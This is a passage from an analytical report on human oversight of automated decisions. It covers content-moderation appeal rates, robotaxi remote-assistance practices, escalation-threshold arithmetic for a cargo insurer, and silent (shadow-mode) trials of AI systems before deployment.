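A high precision figure and a high reversal rate can both be correct, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 posts and 24 of the removals are wrong, in line with its stated precision. If half of those 24 users complain, and so do 2% of the other 976, TikTok will receive about 32 complaints and should reverse 12 of the removals, or 38%. The reversal rate depends as much on who complains as on how often the software errs. Similarly, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports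 that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, which doesn't mean that 30% of all their decisions were wrong.

The number of reversals suggests more clearly than the rate that the 97.6% precision figure is optimistic. TikTok received about 2.5 million complaints a month and reversed 46%, or 6.9 million in six months. Over the same period, it reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms. If 2.4% of those were wrong, TikTok would have made 6.2 million mistakes, fewer than it reversed, even though many users never complain. The comparison is inexact because some complaints concern actions that began with a user's report, and the precision figure applies to automated systems.

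Meta's figures depend heavily on the definition used. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, well below the 96% and 97% in its EU reports. Meta expresses the same mistakes as less than one in 1,000 posts and as about one in ten removals, the figure that will matter more to users whose posts were removed.

### Who reviews, and who can't

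Handling times show that some errors come to light quickly, but the Danish report notes that the platforms don't disclose whether people or software decide complaints. At Instagram, where the median handling time is 12 minutes, software could be deciding many of them, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that made the original decision.

A platform may also have few or no moderators who speak the language of an escalated post. Facebook and Instagram together reported 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish, three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators. Even if a platform sets the same escalation threshold for every language, a doubtful Maltese post may have to wait for one person or go to someone who reads it in translation.

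Users who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent body. The largest public set of results comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where it could see the content, the centre disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions to remove content and 63% of their decisions to leave it up. Like other appeals, these are disputes that users cared enough to pursue, so they aren't typical of all moderation decisions, but they show that many errors remain after the platform's own review. The centre took 65 days on average, and its decisions don't bind the platforms.

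The centre decided another 7,378 cases in the user's favour by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Counting those would raise the share it overturned to 88%, but that figure would reflect platforms' failure to cooperate more than wrong moderation decisions.

Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. People who lose an account can also lose their contacts, photographs or income, so outside review is weakest where a mistake does the most harm. According to the Danish report, account restrictions make up between 53% and 92% of the actions that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X take on their own initiative.

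Outsiders also can't reliably tell which decisions a person made. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its database records as non-automated, even though it had acted almost instantly after users posted the content. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but didn't label a single database record as fully automated. There was also a median delay between a decision and its record of 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, which is too long for outsiders to notice a fault while it is still removing posts.

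### Driving: remote staff who advise the car

A robotaxi resembles an AI agent more than a scoring system does, because it chooses its own actions. Steering and braking have to be autonomous, since a remote operator could not see a hazard and respond in time. But most robotaxi services also employ *remote assistance* staff, whom the car can contact when the right action is unclear.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Their replies, including those from Aurora (2026), Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, describe much the same sequence:

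1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request.
2. Software passes the request to an available member of staff with the right training.
3. That person looks at what the car's sensors show and answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The car checks the suggestion against current conditions, and follows, delays or rejects it.

This reverses the usual roles in an escalated decision, because the person advises and the machine decides. Waymo says in its letter that its cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. May Mobility's arrangement is closer to ordinary escalation, since its staff approve manoeuvres that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, although the vehicle can still refuse.

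The companies differ in how much physical control they allow:

| Company | What remote staff can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Steer, brake or accelerate |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; specialists can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Drive the car |
| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest a path | Drive the car |
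| Tesla | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it directly | Take over above 2 mph, or drive faster than 10 mph |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla says direct control lets it move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it. That could clear a blocked road sooner, but it makes a good connection and an attentive operator much more important.

### How often the cars ask

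All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo calls its request rate a trade secret and argues that the raw number would not be very informative, because so many requests are resolved without help.

The staffing figures don't show how much the cars rely on remote staff. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, more than 400,000 rides a week and about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, or about 43 vehicles per person. If requests took 30 seconds each and staff were busy half the time, the team could answer 4,200 an hour, almost two for each of the roughly 2,400 rides Waymo provides in that time. But the same 70 people could also spend most of their shift waiting for emergencies. To judge how autonomous the service is, a regulator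 would need the number of requests, the share that staff answered before the car solved the problem, and the share of answers that changed what the car did.

Waymo also reports that over its first 127 million autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. As in the mammography trial, the result is for the software and staff combined, so it doesn't show how safe the cars would be without remote staff or how many crashes the staff prevented.

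### When the advice is wrong

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. As a counterexample, the report cites a case that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is less able to check the answer to a question it asked because it couldn't interpret the scene. The retailer would have the same difficulty if its agent asked a reviewer whether a delivery photograph showed the right house and then treated the reply as fact. For questions like these, the reviewer's error rate matters as much as it does when the reviewer makes the final decision.

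Markey's report gives more attention to *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote centre. At Waymo, the median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half the workforce. The report treats the difference as a safety risk, which it would be if staff were steering. But the car keeps driving itself, and a person needs several seconds to study the scene, so an extra tenth of a second matters little. The report doesn't establish that latency caused the school bus error.

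A long queue is a more serious kind of delay, as the San Francisco power cut showed. Zoox sensibly monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Companies handle fatigue less consistently. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at the desk. Without knowing how often its staff receive requests, it is impossible to tell whether Aurora's shifts are exhausting or mostly quiet. Long quiet periods can also dull attention.

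A collision is obvious immediately, but an illegal manoeuvre that hurts nobody may go unnoticed unless a witness complains or someone reviews the recording. Waymo logs all interactions and audits them regularly. It also withdraws a staff member's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This removes weak reviewers quickly, but it could also discourage staff from reporting errors that nobody else has noticed.

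### The industries side by side

The Cigna row describes the plaintiffs' allegations, and the card and lending rows describe the arrangements in the examples above.

| Industry | Kind of system | Runs alone | Escalated | Supervised | Who reviews | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening (MASAI) | Scoring system | The choice of one reader or two | Every scan | Nothing | Radiologists | False alarms at follow-up tests; missed cancers within about two years |
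| Card payments | Scoring system | Most payments | Doubtful payments | Accepted payments that look suspicious | Cardholders, then fraud analysts | Wrong refusals at once; missed fraud when the cardholder notices |
| Lending | Scoring system | Clear approvals and refusals | Borderline applications | Little, because a loan is hard to take back | Underwriters | Bad loans after months or years; wrong refusals almost never |
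| Health claims (Cigna) | Claims-matching software | Denials, in practice | Denials, on paper | Denials that patients appeal | Doctors | When a patient appeals, which few do |
| Content moderation | Mostly scoring systems | Posts the software leaves up | Posts the software can't settle | Automatic removals, through users' appeals | Moderators, possibly other software, then outside bodies | Wrong removals within hours or months; missed posts when someone reports them |
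| Robotaxis | Close to an agent | Steering, braking and most choices on the road | Some unusual manoeuvres, though the car can refuse | Cars that drive on while staff consider a request | Remote assistance staff | Collisions at once; other errors when someone complains or checks the logs |

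## Moving an arrangement from one industry to another

An insurer or a hospital can copy most of the procedure in the retailer's arrangement, but it has to measure the numbers again because they depend on the retailer's own costs, customers and staff.

| Part of the arrangement | What to copy | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting actions | The questions about harm, reversibility and authority | The answers, starting from the new agent's credentials |
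| Escalation threshold | The formula | The cost of a review, the cost of an error, and everyone's accuracy |
| Staffing | The queue formulas | Arrivals, review times and the number of reviewers |
| Logs | Recording the evidence and agent version behind each decision | How long to keep the records, and who may see them |
| Audits | Random samples from every group of cases | Sampling rates and alarm lines |
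| Stop rules | A signal, an automatic response and a named person who may restart | The level that triggers each rule |
| Planted tests | Mixing subtle errors with correct cases | The cases, and the share of errors that reviewers catch |

Evidence of skill is the easiest item to copy by mistake. If the retailer's reviewers catch 80% of planted errors in refund cases, that rate is not evidence of how many a claims specialist would catch.

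### The refund threshold at a cargo insurer

Suppose an insurer uses the same agent to settle claims for damaged cargo. A specialist's review costs $50 and takes half an hour, and a wrong decision costs $10,000. To isolate the effect of the costs, assume the agent is exactly as accurate as it was on refunds and that 1,000 claims a day arrive in the same proportions: 700 in group A, 200 in B and 100 in C.

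The retailer's threshold was 0.90. The insurer's is 1 − 50/10,000 = 0.995, so even group A, at 99%, falls below it.

| Policy | Cost of reviews a day | Mistakes a day | Cost of mistakes a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate C, as the retailer does | $5,000 | 21 | $210,000 | $215,000 |
| Escalate B and C | $15,000 | 7 | $70,000 | $85,000 |
| Escalate everything | $50,000 | 0 | $0 | $50,000 |

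The policy that is cheapest for the retailer costs the insurer more than four times as much as full review. If the insurer left the threshold at 0.90, the agent would still escalate 10% of cases, as it did at the retailer, so the insurer couldn't detect the problem from the escalation rate. Full review would take 500 hours of work a day. With specialists busy 83% of the time, the insurer would need about 75 of them, five times as many as the retailer, even though it handles a tenth as many cases.

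To let the agent handle group A alone, the insurer would have to get the agent's error rate below 0.5% or the cost of a mistake below $5,000. By the rule of three, about 600 claims without a mistake would establish the lower error rate, but an agent that is right 99% of the time has almost no chance of getting that many right in a row. It might be easier to lower the cost by holding payments for a week, if that let staff recover more than half of the money. The insurer could also look for safer cases within the group. If the agent were right on 99.8% of one half and 98.2% of the other, letting it handle the safer 350 claims alone would save $10,500 a day compared with reviewing them.

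The table assumes perfect reviewers. If specialists were wrong on 0.8% of group A claims, each escalated claim would cost $130 on average ($50 for the review and $80 for remaining mistakes), compared with $100 if the agent decided alone. Full review of group A is worthwhile only if specialists get more than 99.5% of those claims right, and the insurer can't assume they will.

### Seven conditions to compare

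The average cost of an error can be hard to estimate when a few mistakes cause most of the loss. If one mistake in 100 costs $1 million and the rest cost almost nothing, the average is $10,000, but a sample of 50 past mistakes has a 60% chance of containing none of the expensive ones. The insurer would then set its threshold far too low. Before the agent starts, the insurer should search several years of records for losses many times larger than the estimate, since even one would reveal the problem.

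The retailer can supervise group B because its bank lets it recall a payment for 24 hours. If the insurer's payments are final within seconds, the same evening check will find mistakes too late to correct them. Managers should track the share of detected mistakes that staff reverse, because the number detected could look satisfactory even if none were being reversed.

Industries differ in how quickly an agent's mistakes come to light. A refund auditor can usually judge a case the same day. A lender may wait a year to learn that a loan was bad, and during that year a daily error chart will stay flat however well or badly the agent decides. Slow feedback can be recognized by the age of mistakes when they are discovered and the share of decisions whose outcome is still unknown. Reviewers need feedback too. In interviews after the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals said that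 without it they couldn't judge how well they or the AI had decided.

*Frequency of hard cases.* If a quarter of the retailer's requests resembled group C, instead of a tenth, reviewers would have 250 hours of work a day and 120 hours to do it in. If the agent recognised the hard cases, a growing queue would reveal the shortage of reviewer time within days. If it didn't, the queue would stay short and the errors would turn up in audits of the cases it had decided confidently.

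Escalation assumes that the reviewer will improve the decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found gains where the person was better than the AI, and the losses described earlier where the AI was better. Their automated follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 newer papers on generative AI. In these, people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, but fell short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of one. A design that helped a firm with expert reviewers could therefore do harm at a firm whose agent is better than its staff. Auditors can test for this by checking the cases where reviewers overruled the agent. If most of those changes were wrong, the reviews are making decisions worse.

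Expertise is also specific to the work. In a case study that IMDA published, the recruitment company X0PA trains users to notice when its agents misread an unusual career path, a skill that people would not learn from years of checking courier records.

Whether people will try to deceive the system depends on who uses it. An agent that answers employees' IT tickets mostly deals with people who want their problem solved. If a company adapts it for the public, some users will test what it lets through. A fixed limit is particularly easy to discover. If claims between $95 and $100 rose from 2% of the total to 8% after the retailer introduced its $100 limit, someone had probably worked out the limit.

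Legal duties differ between industries. Auditing a sample of decisions afterwards may be enough for refunds but unlawful for denials of medical care that a clinician has to decide. The reviewer's task can also change. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. In hiring, a reviewer would have to consider EU non-discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and could not simply rely on the software provider's statistical measure of fairness. It is a warning sign if the organisation can't say who made a decision or what grounds they considered. Lawyers should look for such cases before launch, rather than wait for a complaint from someone who has been harmed.

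### Tests in more than one field

The argument for general frameworks is that the same questions are useful across industries. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for documenting who monitors an AI system, what they can see, how they decide and how they can intervene. It covers people who correct individual outputs, developers who watch for trends and staff who enforce legal duties. The paper applies the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

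The researchers tested whether people could fill in the template sensibly, which is useful to know, but did not measure whether it prevented errors. They call it generalisable and add that its implementation depends on regulation, technical maturity and organisational culture.

Some agent behaviour also carries over between industries. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and measures whether it notices and asks. Models passed 75–89% of tasks with complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. Each model family failed in its own way across domains, and when one model was trained to ask better questions, the gains transferred between domains. Buyers therefore have reason to take an agent's poor record in another industry seriously, but a good record is weaker evidence because missing information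 is only one reason to escalate.

Written rules seem to transfer between industries better than an agent's unaided judgement. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios involving files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models tested on such cases scored between 97.3% and 100%. When the scenario left room for judgement, asking the same question in equivalent ways changed how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. The three human annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the scenarios. The insurer can't assume that "ask when appropriate" means the same thing to its agent, its specialists and the retailer that wrote the instruction.

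DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's result on film ratings fits this pattern. Their model could apply the escalation formula in a new field, but someone still had to supply the accuracy figure.

The opposing view is that oversight depends mainly on local work. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence in context* that clinical AI lacks evidence of performance, equity and safety in the places that use it. The spread of results in *AutoAnalysis* supports them. In its comparison with the better of human and AI, about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. Results tended to be better where people and AI divided the work, but *AutoAnalysis* warns that the division may not be the cause.

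The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues is the closest of these studies to a direct test of one oversight design in two industries, with 705 participants from banking and 706 from human resources. Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers pooled the two fields when estimating discrimination, so their estimates don't show whether oversight worked better in one of them. Participants' stated preferences did differ by country. Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, so a bank that measured its reviewers' bias in Italy would still have to measure it in Germany.

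Together, these studies support copying questions, written rules and test methods from one industry to another, but not thresholds. None of them measured whether the same arrangement reduced harm in two industries.

### What a silent trial can reveal

In a *silent trial*, also called shadow mode, the agent processes live cases while people decide them as usual. The people don't see the agent's proposals, which have no effect on the cases.

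In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe how one trial revealed a failure that ordinary testing had missed. Their model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. In the original test, it scored a random obstructed kidney higher than a random unobstructed one 90% of the time. In the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, that figure fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the threshold carried over from development flagged every kidney.

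The main cause was the format of the image files. The team had developed the model on JPEG files, and the new images were PNGs. Converting them raised the figure to about 85%. The researchers had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Obstructed kidneys were also more common, at 26% compared with 11%. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped.

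The model's scores again separated the kidneys more likely to be obstructed from the others, but the old threshold was still wrong for those scores. It flagged about two thirds of the unobstructed kidneys, compared with less than a third in the original test. After the team retrained the model with the trial data, it flagged just under half of the unobstructed kidneys in a second silent trial and missed very few obstructed ones.

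Many silent trials are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the facts about patients at that site. There were no formal guidelines for such trials. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, researchers on McCradden's project are developing some and would like silent trials to become mandatory.

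### A short trial procedure

The cargo insurer could proceed in four steps:

1. Run the agent silently on 2,000 live claims, after a cheaper rehearsal on past ones.
2. Compare its proposals with the specialists' decisions. Where they differ, an independent expert decides the claim without knowing who proposed what. The expert also checks a random sample of the claims on which they agreed.
3. Recompute the threshold for each group from the insurer's own costs and error rates.
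4. Begin staged release, with a specialist approving every decision at first.

Suppose the agent and the specialists disagree on 160 claims, and the expert sides with the specialists on 100 and with the agent on 60. The expert then checks 200 of the 1,840 agreements and finds two wrong, which suggests about 18 shared mistakes. The agent was therefore wrong on about 118 claims (5.9%) and the specialists on about 78 (3.9%). At $10,000 a mistake, that two-point difference is worth $200 a claim, four times the price of a review. The specialists may be much better than the agent on disputes and no better on simple claims, so the insurer should repeat the calculation for each group. The number of shared mistakes is uncertain, because two errors in 200 are compatible with anywhere from about two to 65 among the 1,840 agreements.

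The 360 expert checks would cost $18,000 at the ordinary price of a review, less than two mistakes.

Running an agent silently, or in shadow mode, also exposes work that nobody has written down. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) calls shadow mode the most important discipline in a company's first 90 days with an agent. Among the problems it reveals, the paper lists missing data, false escalations and hidden corrections by employees. For example, a specialist may routinely fix a shipper's mistyped container number before looking at the claim, while the agent uses the number as typed.

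The results of the shadow period can then determine the settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system whose developers used its shadow period to choose the configuration and prepare the safety documents. For the move to live work, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) proposes letting the agent take minor steps while a person still approves the action that closes each case.

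A silent trial can't show how people will behave once the agent's proposals count. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can test accuracy and technical reliability on incoming cases, but can't directly show a reduction in workload. The specialists in the insurer's trial decide without seeing the agent's answer, so their 3.9% error rate may rise when they do see it. Fraudsters also have no reason to probe the agent while it isn't paying claims. The insurer needs planted tests and close monitoring during staged release to cover both risks.

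The agent may change its behaviour too. All ten models Pochampally tested stopped to ask the user less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The insurer should therefore give the agent working copies of its tools during the trial, with simulated payments, and count how often it escalates.

The insurer may need to run the agent silently more than once. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep computer systems running, recommends returning an agent to this "shadow mode" if its unsupported actions increase or the data it receives about those systems changes. For the insurer, a new claims form or a different format for damage photographs would justify another silent run.
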